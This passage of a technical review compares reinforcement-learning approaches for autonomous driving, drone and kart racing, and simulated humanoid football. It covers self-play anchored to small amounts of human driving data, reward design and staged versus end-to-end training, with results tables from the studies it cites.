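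More capable self-play policies do have trouble with unfamiliar drivers, though the tests that show this use other kinds of partner rather than cars trained in separate runs. In the interactive scenes of *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the self-play policy with a simple reward scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. SMART, a model trained on recordings to predict traffic, scored 33.3 and 37.7 with the same two sets of partners. The self-play policy's lead fell from about 26 points to about 1 when the other cars followed human paths.

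### Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of driving

In June 2026, a team from New York University, Princeton and elsewhere, including Vinitsky, published *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They tried to steer self-play towards human conventions with a method they call spiced self-play.

They began by training an "anchor", a network that imitates human drivers. The smallest dataset that produced a useful anchor was 200 Waymo recordings of 9 seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. They used only the path of the recording car, which an expert drove by hand, because the sensors' estimates of other cars' paths contain more errors. For each tenth of a second, they worked out the action that would have moved a simulated car in the same way. They then trained the anchor τ to minimise −log τ(a | o) over the recorded pairs of observation o and action a, which maximises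 the probability it assigns to the human's actions.

On its own, this anchor reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of tests with replayed human drivers.

The team then freezes the anchor and trains a new policy π from random weights through self-play. Each car earns +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The anchor enters through an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

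loss = loss_PPO + λ · E[ Σ_a τ(a | o) log( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ) ]

The sum over actions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the two networks' probabilities match for every action, and it grows when π gives a low probability to actions that have a high probability under the anchor. E averages over the situations that the learning cars reach themselves. λ sets the strength of the pull toward the anchor, and the team used λ = 0.075. With λ = 0, the method becomes ordinary self-play, which was their main comparison. Both versions trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

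In the narrow-gap example, suppose the anchor comes from a town where the left car goes first, so it yields with probability 0.9 when it is on the right. A policy that does the same has a divergence of zero. A policy that yields with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9) ≈ 1.76, which adds 0.13 to the loss. This penalty is small, but the two conventions earn the same reward, so it may be enough to determine which one the policy learns. That could explain how so little data has a large effect.

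The 30 minutes cover only the demonstrated actions. For both versions, the simulator took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded Waymo scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. More scenes made the cars much safer, as in the team's tests without human data. Anchored cars caused a collision in 14 per cent of tests with replayed humans after training on 10 scenes, and in 0.7 per cent after 50,000.

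### Results among copies and replayed humans

The main test used 10,000 new scenes in which the policy controlled one car and every other vehicle followed its recorded path. A collision counted as the tested car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and it was moving towards that vehicle. This rule excludes collisions in which a replayed car hits the tested car from behind. The last three columns of the table come from this test. Success means reaching the goal without any collision or leaving the road.

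| Method | Human driving data | Collisions among copies (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | None | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.8 | 37.9 |
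| SMART | 52 days | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

Anchoring the cars to 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The anchored cars also hit each other less, so coordinating better with people did not make them coordinate worse among themselves. But their success rate hardly changed, because they left the road more than twice as often. Whether this is a good trade-off for a real car would depend on what is beside the road.

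SMART wasn't trained to reach a particular destination, so its low success rate exaggerates its weakness. At-fault collisions are a fairer comparison, and on that measure anchored self-play did better with 30 minutes of human driving data than SMART did with 2,500 times as much.

The anchored cars' collisions were also less severe. The team estimated how much each at-fault collision changed the tested car's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) in about 50 of the ordinary self-play cars' 213 collisions (23.3 per cent) and about one of the anchored cars' 62 (2.0 per cent). The size of the improvement is uncertain because the figures for the ordinary cars are inconsistent. The shares of collisions above 5 and 15 mph imply an average change of at least 2.4 metres per second, but the reported average is 2.1.

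In the team's videos, the anchored cars keep longer distances, avoid cutting in, and yield at junctions more often. Their trips also took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for ordinary self-play.

The reward seems to cause much of the hurry. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. If a crash at the end of the trip subtracts one point, discounted in the same way, rushing earns more reward on average as long as it adds less than about an 11 per cent chance of crashing. Knox and colleagues calculated this kind of trade-off between speed and crash risk for other rewards. Human data partly corrected the hurry here, and a larger crash penalty or a discount factor closer to 1 might have done so too, but the team didn't test either.

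### Harder scenes and drivers who react

Replayed traffic gives an advantage to a car that matches the human driver's timing. The other recorded drivers moved around where that driver was at each moment, so a car that stays close to the same positions will usually find the road clear. Anchoring reduced the car's average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, so some of the drop in collisions may come from better timing alone.

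Results from the team's 200 hardest scenes, those in which the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often, support this explanation. The team also tested the cars in these scenes among drivers controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, which do react. The table gives the rate of at-fault collisions.

| Method | Replayed humans (%) | Intelligent Driver Model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 4.9 | 3.8 |
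| Anchored, 30 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Anchored, 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Anchored, 30 hours | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7 | Not tested |

The anchor with 30 minutes of data nearly halved collisions with replayed humans but cut those with reacting drivers by only about a quarter. With 3 hours of data, the reduction in collisions with reacting drivers was within the margin of error. SMART also did about as well as the 30-minute anchor in these scenes, so the advantage over imitation in the main test did not extend to the encounters that need the most coordination. The team suggests that the training scenes contain too few such encounters and proposes giving the difficult ones more weight.

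Another of their experiments shows that a car can do very well in the replay test without learning to negotiate. They trained some cars directly among replayed humans, without self-play, so these cars never met a driver who responded to them in training. The cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replay tests, the best result of all, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of tests among copies of themselves.

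The study also doesn't mix cars from separate anchored runs, so it doesn't directly test whether the anchor leads independent runs to the same convention. Vinitsky and colleagues did mix cars from separate runs in 2022.

### SPACeR's larger reference model

*SPACeR*, from the company Applied Intuition and several universities, appeared eight months earlier and relies on far more human data. Its reference model is a version of SMART that learned from all 500,000 Waymo training scenes. During training, this model observes every road user, while each learning car sees only its surroundings. Every action by a car earns an additional reward of

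α log π_ref(a | s)

where π_ref is the reference model and s is the whole scene. Common human actions therefore lose little and rare ones lose a lot. Because the score applies to one car at one moment, it also helps with credit assignment.

SPACeR uses a KL divergence too, but in the opposite direction:

Σ_a π(a | o) log( π(a | o) / π_ref(a | s) )

Suppose people at the gap go half the time and yield half the time. For a policy that always yields, SPACeR's formula gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. In spiced self-play the divergence would be infinite, because the policy gives no probability to going, which people often do. SPACeR therefore makes it easier for a car to settle on one human option, while spiced self-play pushes it to keep both. SPACeR tried both directions of the divergence on a simpler baseline and reports that the choice didn't affect its main conclusions.

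The team measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated speeds, distances and road positions with recordings. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR scored 0.741, and the reference model's own method scored 0.766. SPACeR's policy has about a fiftieth as many weights as the reference model and simulates roughly ten times as many scenes per second, which matters because its main purpose is to provide traffic for testing other driving systems.

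The two projects' results seem to differ on how good the human model has to be. In the SPACeR experiments, anchoring to a simple imitator raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716, even though the imitator had learned from the full dataset. In spiced self-play, a similar anchor trained on 30 minutes of data raised it from 0.680 to 0.725. Spiced self-play trained for 20 times as many steps and used a stronger pull toward the human model, and either could explain the difference. SPACeR also reached 0.73 with a much smaller reference model that scored only 0.64 itself, which suggests that the human model can be fairly crude.

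An agent with a high realism score can still drive unsafely. SMART was more realistic than spiced self-play, at 0.755 against 0.725, but caused more collisions in the main replay test. SPACeR also reports scenes in which sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to collide, and simulated cars that avoided each other scored low on the benchmark.

### Whether human data replaces reward design

Human data replaced some of the reward in both spiced self-play and SPACeR. Gigaflow used separate reward terms for lane position, direction and comfort, and spiced self-play needs none of them. SPACeR could even remove the reward for reaching a goal. Its realism score was 0.74 with only the reference model's KL term and penalties for crashing and leaving the road, compared with 0.73 with the KL term and the goal reward but without those penalties.

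But both teams kept the crash penalties in their main experiments, and the SPACeR team gives no crash rate for the version without them. The 30-minute anchor also drove poorly after imitation, so its successor gained most of its skill from reward and self-play. Human data mainly influenced how the cars drove when several ways of driving earned similar rewards. Conventions require some outside information of this kind, because the reward at the narrow gap is the same whichever side goes first. A designer can write the rule down, as Gigaflow's designers did for which side of the road to drive on, or let the car learn it from people.

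Choosing whose driving to imitate is also a design decision. The anchor's demonstrators were expert drivers in Waymo's cars, and drivers who were less careful or from a different city might have taught other habits. The designer also sets λ, which determines how much reward a car should give up to drive like a person. Setting λ is similar to weighting a penalty, though it is less work than tuning Gigaflow's long list of reward terms.

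Using human data is compatible with the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Silver and colleagues expect an agent to learn by observing others in its environment, and speculate that this could bring many of the benefits of copying demonstrations. Self-play includes no people to observe, so human data makes up for their absence. A car that learned among real drivers might acquire their conventions from reward alone, but it would also have to make its early mistakes around them.

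### What stand-ins for people leave out

Even the lowest collision rates here are very high by road standards. Ten thousand scenes of at most 9 seconds add up to no more than 25 hours of driving, so 62 at-fault collisions mean at least one every 24 minutes on average. Some were probably unavoidable, because a replayed car can cut in without leaving time to react. The rate therefore can't be used to predict collisions in real traffic, where the other driver might have braked.

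More reactive traffic does not necessarily react as people do. SPACeR used its cars as traffic for dozens of driving systems and compared the systems' scores with their scores in replayed recordings. The two sets of scores agreed less than when the traffic came from the reference model's method. SPACeR takes this as a sign that its cars react more realistically. But unrealistic reactions would also lower the agreement, and the test included no human drivers to show which explanation is right.

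The spiced self-play paper calls it an open question how far results with replays and the Intelligent Driver Model carry over to the road. The scenes are also too short for people to get used to the car. A driver who meets it at the same narrow gap every morning may stop slowing down after learning that it always yields, and a recording made before the car existed can't contain that response.

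## Evidence from racing and simulated football

A race has a winner, and crashes in simulation injure nobody, so researchers can reward the result itself and let agents fail as often as they need to. Three experiments, with a drone, a kart and a simulated humanoid, test whether control and interaction with others are better learned together or separately. The three bodies differ greatly in how hard they are to control, which seems to affect the answer.

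### Drones that learn by racing each other

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two simulated drones together, each with its own network. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate ahead of its opponent, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race, 0.1 for each step in contact with something, and a little for commanding fast rotations. A lap of either track has six gate passes, so it was worth up to 110 points in the lead and 30 behind. The reward had no term for speed, overtaking or blocking.

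Drone racing researchers usually reward progress at every time step instead:

r_t = d_{t−1} − d_t

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones with each kind of reward, both alone and against an opponent. In the version with an opponent, the progress reward also included a bonus for overtaking. The simulator, the randomised conditions and the drone were the same throughout. In every case, a fixed controller turned the network's commands for thrust and rotation into motor forces.

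The table shows the results of 50 simulated three-lap runs for the drones that were trained alone. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it.

| Track | Progress reward: lap time (s) | Runs completed (%) | Sparse reward: lap time (s) | Runs completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 | 100 | 5.29 | 100 |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | No laps | 0 | 5.72 | 98 |
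| Complex track | 5.68 | 98 | 6.42 | 94 |
| Complex track, obstacles | No laps | 0 | 10.08 | 0 |

Without obstacles, the progress reward produced laps that were 10 to 12 per cent shorter. With obstacles, it failed completely, which Pasumarti and colleagues attribute to the points a drone loses when it moves away from a gate. But the drone regains those points when it flies back. If it starts 3 metres from the gate, backs off by 1 metre and then flies through, it loses 1 point and gains 4, which is the same total as for a direct flight, apart from discounting. The learner has to try moving away before it can discover this, so the reward probably hindered exploration more than it changed which route was best.

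The drone trained with the sparse reward and an opponent won an average of 91.17 per cent of its simulated races against the three other types of drone on four track layouts. Without obstacles, it beat the progress-trained solo drone in all 50 races on the figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the complex track. It flew faster on the complex track, averaging 5.9 metres per second against a competitive opponent, compared with 5.01 for the progress-trained drone alone. Its win rates with obstacles are less informative because most of its rivals could not complete the course.

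In real flight, the competitive drone's average speed differed from the simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the progress-trained solo drone. The competitive drone also crashed less often, and only it completed the real figure of eight with obstacles. These results come from very few flights, as each pairing flew three races of three laps. On the real figure of eight without obstacles, the two drones had the same average win rate against all opponents, although the competitive drone won the races between them.

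The experiment varies the reward and the presence of an opponent, but it does not include staged training, so the solo drone trained on progress never had a second stage in which to learn about opponents. The fairest way to measure the effect of competition is to compare the competitive drone with the solo drone trained on the same sparse reward. The solo drone lost most of those races. Even this comparison may slightly favor competitive training, because Pasumarti and colleagues kept the better of the two drones from each competitive run.

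### Why a race suits a plain reward

An opponent makes the sparse reward far more sensitive to speed. A drone flying alone collects its points at any speed, and flying faster helps only through discounting or by fitting in more laps. In a race, a drone that reaches the last gate of a lap a tenth of a second behind its rival earns 5 points instead of 60. If the two are evenly matched, a small improvement can change who wins, and when one improves, the other has to fly faster to keep up. In training, the lead in total reward switched repeatedly between the two drones.

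The trained drone also slowed down once its opponent had crashed and speed no longer mattered. On the complex track, its average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, and its speed through the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. This is good evidence that it had learned to fly fast as a means of winning, as Silver and colleagues would expect.

But the same reward makes large risks worthwhile. Suppose a drone is behind at the last gate and can either follow its rival through for 5 points or try to overtake for 60, losing 2 if it crashes. Ignoring later laps, overtaking is the better choice when its probability of success, p, satisfies

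60p − 2(1 − p) > 5

which means when p is above about 11 per cent. Later laps raise this threshold, since a drone that crashes can't earn anything from them. In a simulator, a failed attempt costs some points and provides useful experience. On a road, a driver who accepted such odds would be a menace.

A merge also has no natural winner, and a reward for getting through first would encourage cars to cut in. In one real drone race, the leader took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. Such blocking is useful in a race, but a car that did the same to a neighbouring car would cause a crash.

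### Drones from other training runs

The competitive drone had trouble with unfamiliar behaviour on the real track. All three of its races against the drone trained with progress and overtaking rewards ended in draws, because that drone flew erratically and the competitive drone crashed too, twice while clearly ahead.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares several training methods in more than 64,000 simulated races between four drones. Drones trained alone had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most races. They all tended to take the same racing line, so when four copies raced each other, they had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate.

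Four drones with separate networks trained together, learned to take complementary lines and almost never collided. But when one of them raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average. The group had learned a convention about who flies where, which stopped working when the partners changed, as in the narrow-gap example.

The most reliable method was league play, in which a drone trains against earlier versions of itself and a fixed set of 20 other policies. Drones trained this way averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, only 0.03 seconds slower than drones trained alone. In tests with one to eight copies of the same policy, they crashed in 23.30 per cent of cases on average, compared with 77.99 per cent for those trained alone. In four real races, three league-trained drones flew against a five-time Swiss champion. The drones completed 91.67 per cent of the distance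 on average and the champion 58.33 per cent, but a motion-capture system gave the drones everyone's position, while he relied on a camera.

Yet the solo drones won the largest share of the simulated races. If only first place counts, a fast drone that often crashes may be the better entrant. A clear win signal makes training easier, but winning can be a poor guide to safety.

The league-trained drones also had a solo stage, and their gates started at twice the normal size. The study does not include a comparison with drones trained without stages. Pasumarti and colleagues' two drones learned to fly and race together from the start, so solo practice was not essential for a simpler race.

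### A tactical planner for teams of karts

In *Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing*, Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022) raced teams of two karts against each other in simulation. The kart behind had more responsibility for avoiding a collision, and a kart could change lanes only a limited number of times on a straight. These rules are easy to state but hard to include in an ordinary controller's equations.

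The designers therefore put a planner above the controller. About once a second, the planner treats the next eight checkpoints, some 80 metres or more of track, as a board game in which each kart chooses a lane and a speed at every checkpoint. It rules out moves that break the lane-change limit or bring two karts to the same place at nearly the same time. Then it searches possible sequences of moves to find a low value of

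T_own + ζ T_teammate − (1 + ζ) × average T_opponents

where T is the time at which a kart reaches the last of those checkpoints and ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a teammate's time matters. In an invented example, a kart can slow down by 0.5 seconds to block an opponent, which saves its teammate 0.4 seconds and delays the opponents by 0.2 seconds on average. With ζ = 0, blocking changes the total by 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, so the planner rejects it. With ζ = 1, the change is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the planner prefers to block.

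Below the planner, either a learned policy or a mathematical controller tries to follow the chosen path. Thakkar and colleagues compared both versions with end-to-end learning, which had no planner, and with two systems that followed a racing line calculated in advance. Each team drove 384 races, half on an oval and half on a more complex track that the learners had not trained on. Each kart that finished earned its team 10, 7.5, 6 or 4 points, depending on the kart's place. The last column gives the combined number of illegal lane changes a team made and collisions it caused.

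| System | First places | Points per race | Violations per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with learned controller | 254 | 14.93 | 1.61 |
| End-to-end learning | 224 | 13.20 | 1.67 |
| Fixed line with learned controller | 175 | 13.51 | 2.14 |
| Planner with mathematical controller | 175 | 12.89 | 1.91 |
| Fixed line with mathematical controller | 132 | 12.56 | 1.78 |

The planner clearly helped the learned controller win and score as a team. It made almost no difference to total violations compared with end-to-end learning, even though its plans had to obey the rules. The planner and controller run separately, so a kart may swerve to avoid another kart while the planner is still using old information. The controller can then break a rule without the planner stopping it, whereas the fixed safety rules proposed for public roads filter the path the car will actually follow.

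The fixed racing line shows that dividing the task poorly can be worse than not dividing it at all. With that line, the learned controller won fewer races and broke more rules than the end-to-end system. Teammates often hit each other because both headed for the same part of the track, much like the drones that had trained alone.

The planner with the mathematical controller strayed an average of 0.44 metres from the planned lane, compared with 1.13 metres for the learned controller, but it won far fewer races. Thakkar and colleagues think the learned controller won more races partly because it could ignore bad plans.

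The learned systems used the same training algorithm, network size and 8 million training steps, but their reward weights differed. The planner also gave its controller extra information about the route and the other karts' likely moves, while the end-to-end policy received only nearby points along the centre of the track. The end-to-end policy's reward was also tailored to racing, with bonuses for speed, direction and passing checkpoints, and penalties for swerving and for getting close to walls or other karts. The experiment therefore tests the value of a planner more than whether one reward is enough.

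The end-to-end team won slightly more races on the oval than the team with the planner and learned controller, but many fewer on the complex track. Thakkar and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the policy had become too specialized to its training tracks. The result doesn't show that end-to-end learning must overfit, because the policy had trained only on ovals of two sizes, while the planner could account for the new track's shape during the race.

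More recent work weakens that explanation further. *End2Race* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an end-to-end policy for one-tenth-scale cars could race on new tracks and against unfamiliar opponents, and substantially outperformed rule-based systems. Each race had only two cars, so the work did not test teamwork. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) also describes using reinforcement learning to combine perception, planning and control in one system. But according to Pasumarti and colleagues, this line of work still adds an overtaking term to its reward.

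### Football with a body that falls over

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) trained humanoid players for two-a-side matches. Each player's joints have 56 degrees of freedom, and the player chooses a target position for each about 33 times a second. It has to learn to run, kick and get up after a fall before it can pass to a teammate.

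Training had three stages. In the movement stage, separate policies learned to imitate short clips from an hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of people playing football. Liu and colleagues combined these policies into a motor module, a network that turns a general intention to move into commands for the joints. The module stayed fixed from then on. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes the same approach used on a real robot that dribbles a ball.

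In four solo drills, the players then learned to follow a moving target, dribble, shoot and kick the ball to a target. For each drill, Liu and colleagues trained another network, a "drill prior", to reproduce the general behaviour without being given the specific target.

In the last stage, populations of 16 players learned by playing full matches against each other. They earned rewards for scoring and lost them for conceding, with two shaping terms for moving towards the ball and sending it towards the goal. An outer loop replaced weaker players with altered copies of others and adjusted the weights of the rewards, according to match results. The training objective also kept each player close to the drills:

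J − λ · E[ Σ_t KL(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄) ]

J is the expected reward, π is the player's policy, the μs are the drill priors and the βs are their weights. As with SPACeR's human model, a player can follow one of several options without a large penalty. If the four weights are equal, a player that copies one drill exactly has a divergence of at most log 4, or about 1.39. CM3 carries its solo policy's parameters into the second stage, whereas the drills here only pull the new policy towards useful behaviour.

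Teamwork developed late in training. During the first 24 hours, the players learned to run and get up, but teammates crowded around the ball. Later, one usually went for the ball while the other moved up the pitch. By the end, exactly one teammate was near the ball more than 85 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent of touches were passes of at least 5 metres. None of the rewards were for passing or spreading out.

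### What happened without the drills

Liu and colleagues trained three populations under each of four conditions. All four conditions used the same motor module, and any that included drills used the same sets of drills.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and shaping terms | Best performance in all three populations |
| Drills, no shaping terms | Players scored goals but moved slowly and could not get up after falling |
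| Shaping terms, no drills | Two populations rolled across the pitch; the third ran, but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
| Drills, shaping terms and two teamwork rewards | Good play, but generally worse than without the teamwork rewards |

The drills greatly improved control. Rolling towards the ball also earns the reward for approaching it, so a player can make progress without ever learning to stand. Once it has learned to roll well, its first attempts to run will probably be slower than rolling, which discourages further attempts.

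Adding hand-designed teamwork rewards, for kicking towards a teammate and for covering more of the pitch, did not help. The ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward terms conflicted and that a population of 16 was too small to tune so many weights.

Players trained without drills got less total practice than those trained with them. Each set of drills used 17.5 billion simulation steps, compared with 80 billion steps of matches in the main experiment, and players without drills received no extra matches to make up the difference. More matches might not have helped players that had settled into rolling, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. The experiment also can't show whether imitation was necessary, because all the players, including those trained without drills, moved using a motor module learned from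 human recordings.

### How the body changes the case for stages

Useful behaviour is much harder to find by chance when a body has many joints. If each command had to fall in the right third of its range, independently of the others, a drone with four commands would get them all right about once in 81 attempts, and a humanoid with 56 would do so about once in 5 × 10²⁶. Real joints allow far more error, and many hardly affect balance, but the difference explains why random exploration can produce a flying drone more easily than a running footballer.

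The drone also had a fixed controller to stabilise its rotation. Because its body was simple and already partly controlled, it could learn the rest through competition. Two teams of footballers that can't yet stay on their feet would probably score very rarely, and if only goals are rewarded, a goalless match gives no reward. Even a goal gives very little information about which of a player's 56 joint commands to change. Imitation and drills gave the players much more direct guidance before they had to deal with each other.

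A car is closer to the drone on this measure. It has few commands, stays upright and can stop, so staged training helps it less than it helps a humanoid. Cars do have to coordinate with people, but in the football experiment, the stages mainly helped the simulated players learn to move, and the players learned teamwork by playing matches.

Recent robot research supports staged practice for football movements. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares staged and single-stage training over the same total number of iterations, which avoids the unequal practice in the 2021 study. The staged robot shot more accurately and reliably. One variant moved the most like a human but shot poorly, so imitation alone was not enough to shoot well. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) finds that methods using human recordings produce more human-like movement than PPO with the same task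 reward, but this comparison measures style, not success on the pitch.

Newer systems also combine skills in one policy. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) calls end-to-end reinforcement learning for humanoid football a major change, but notes that an important early system depended on motion capture and could not leave the laboratory. Liu and colleagues use "end-to-end" for their own three-stage method, so the term does not rule out stages. These robot studies also do not settle how teamwork should be taught. *SkillX* (2026), for example, trains a single robot to switch between football skills on command and leaves teammates and opponents to future work.
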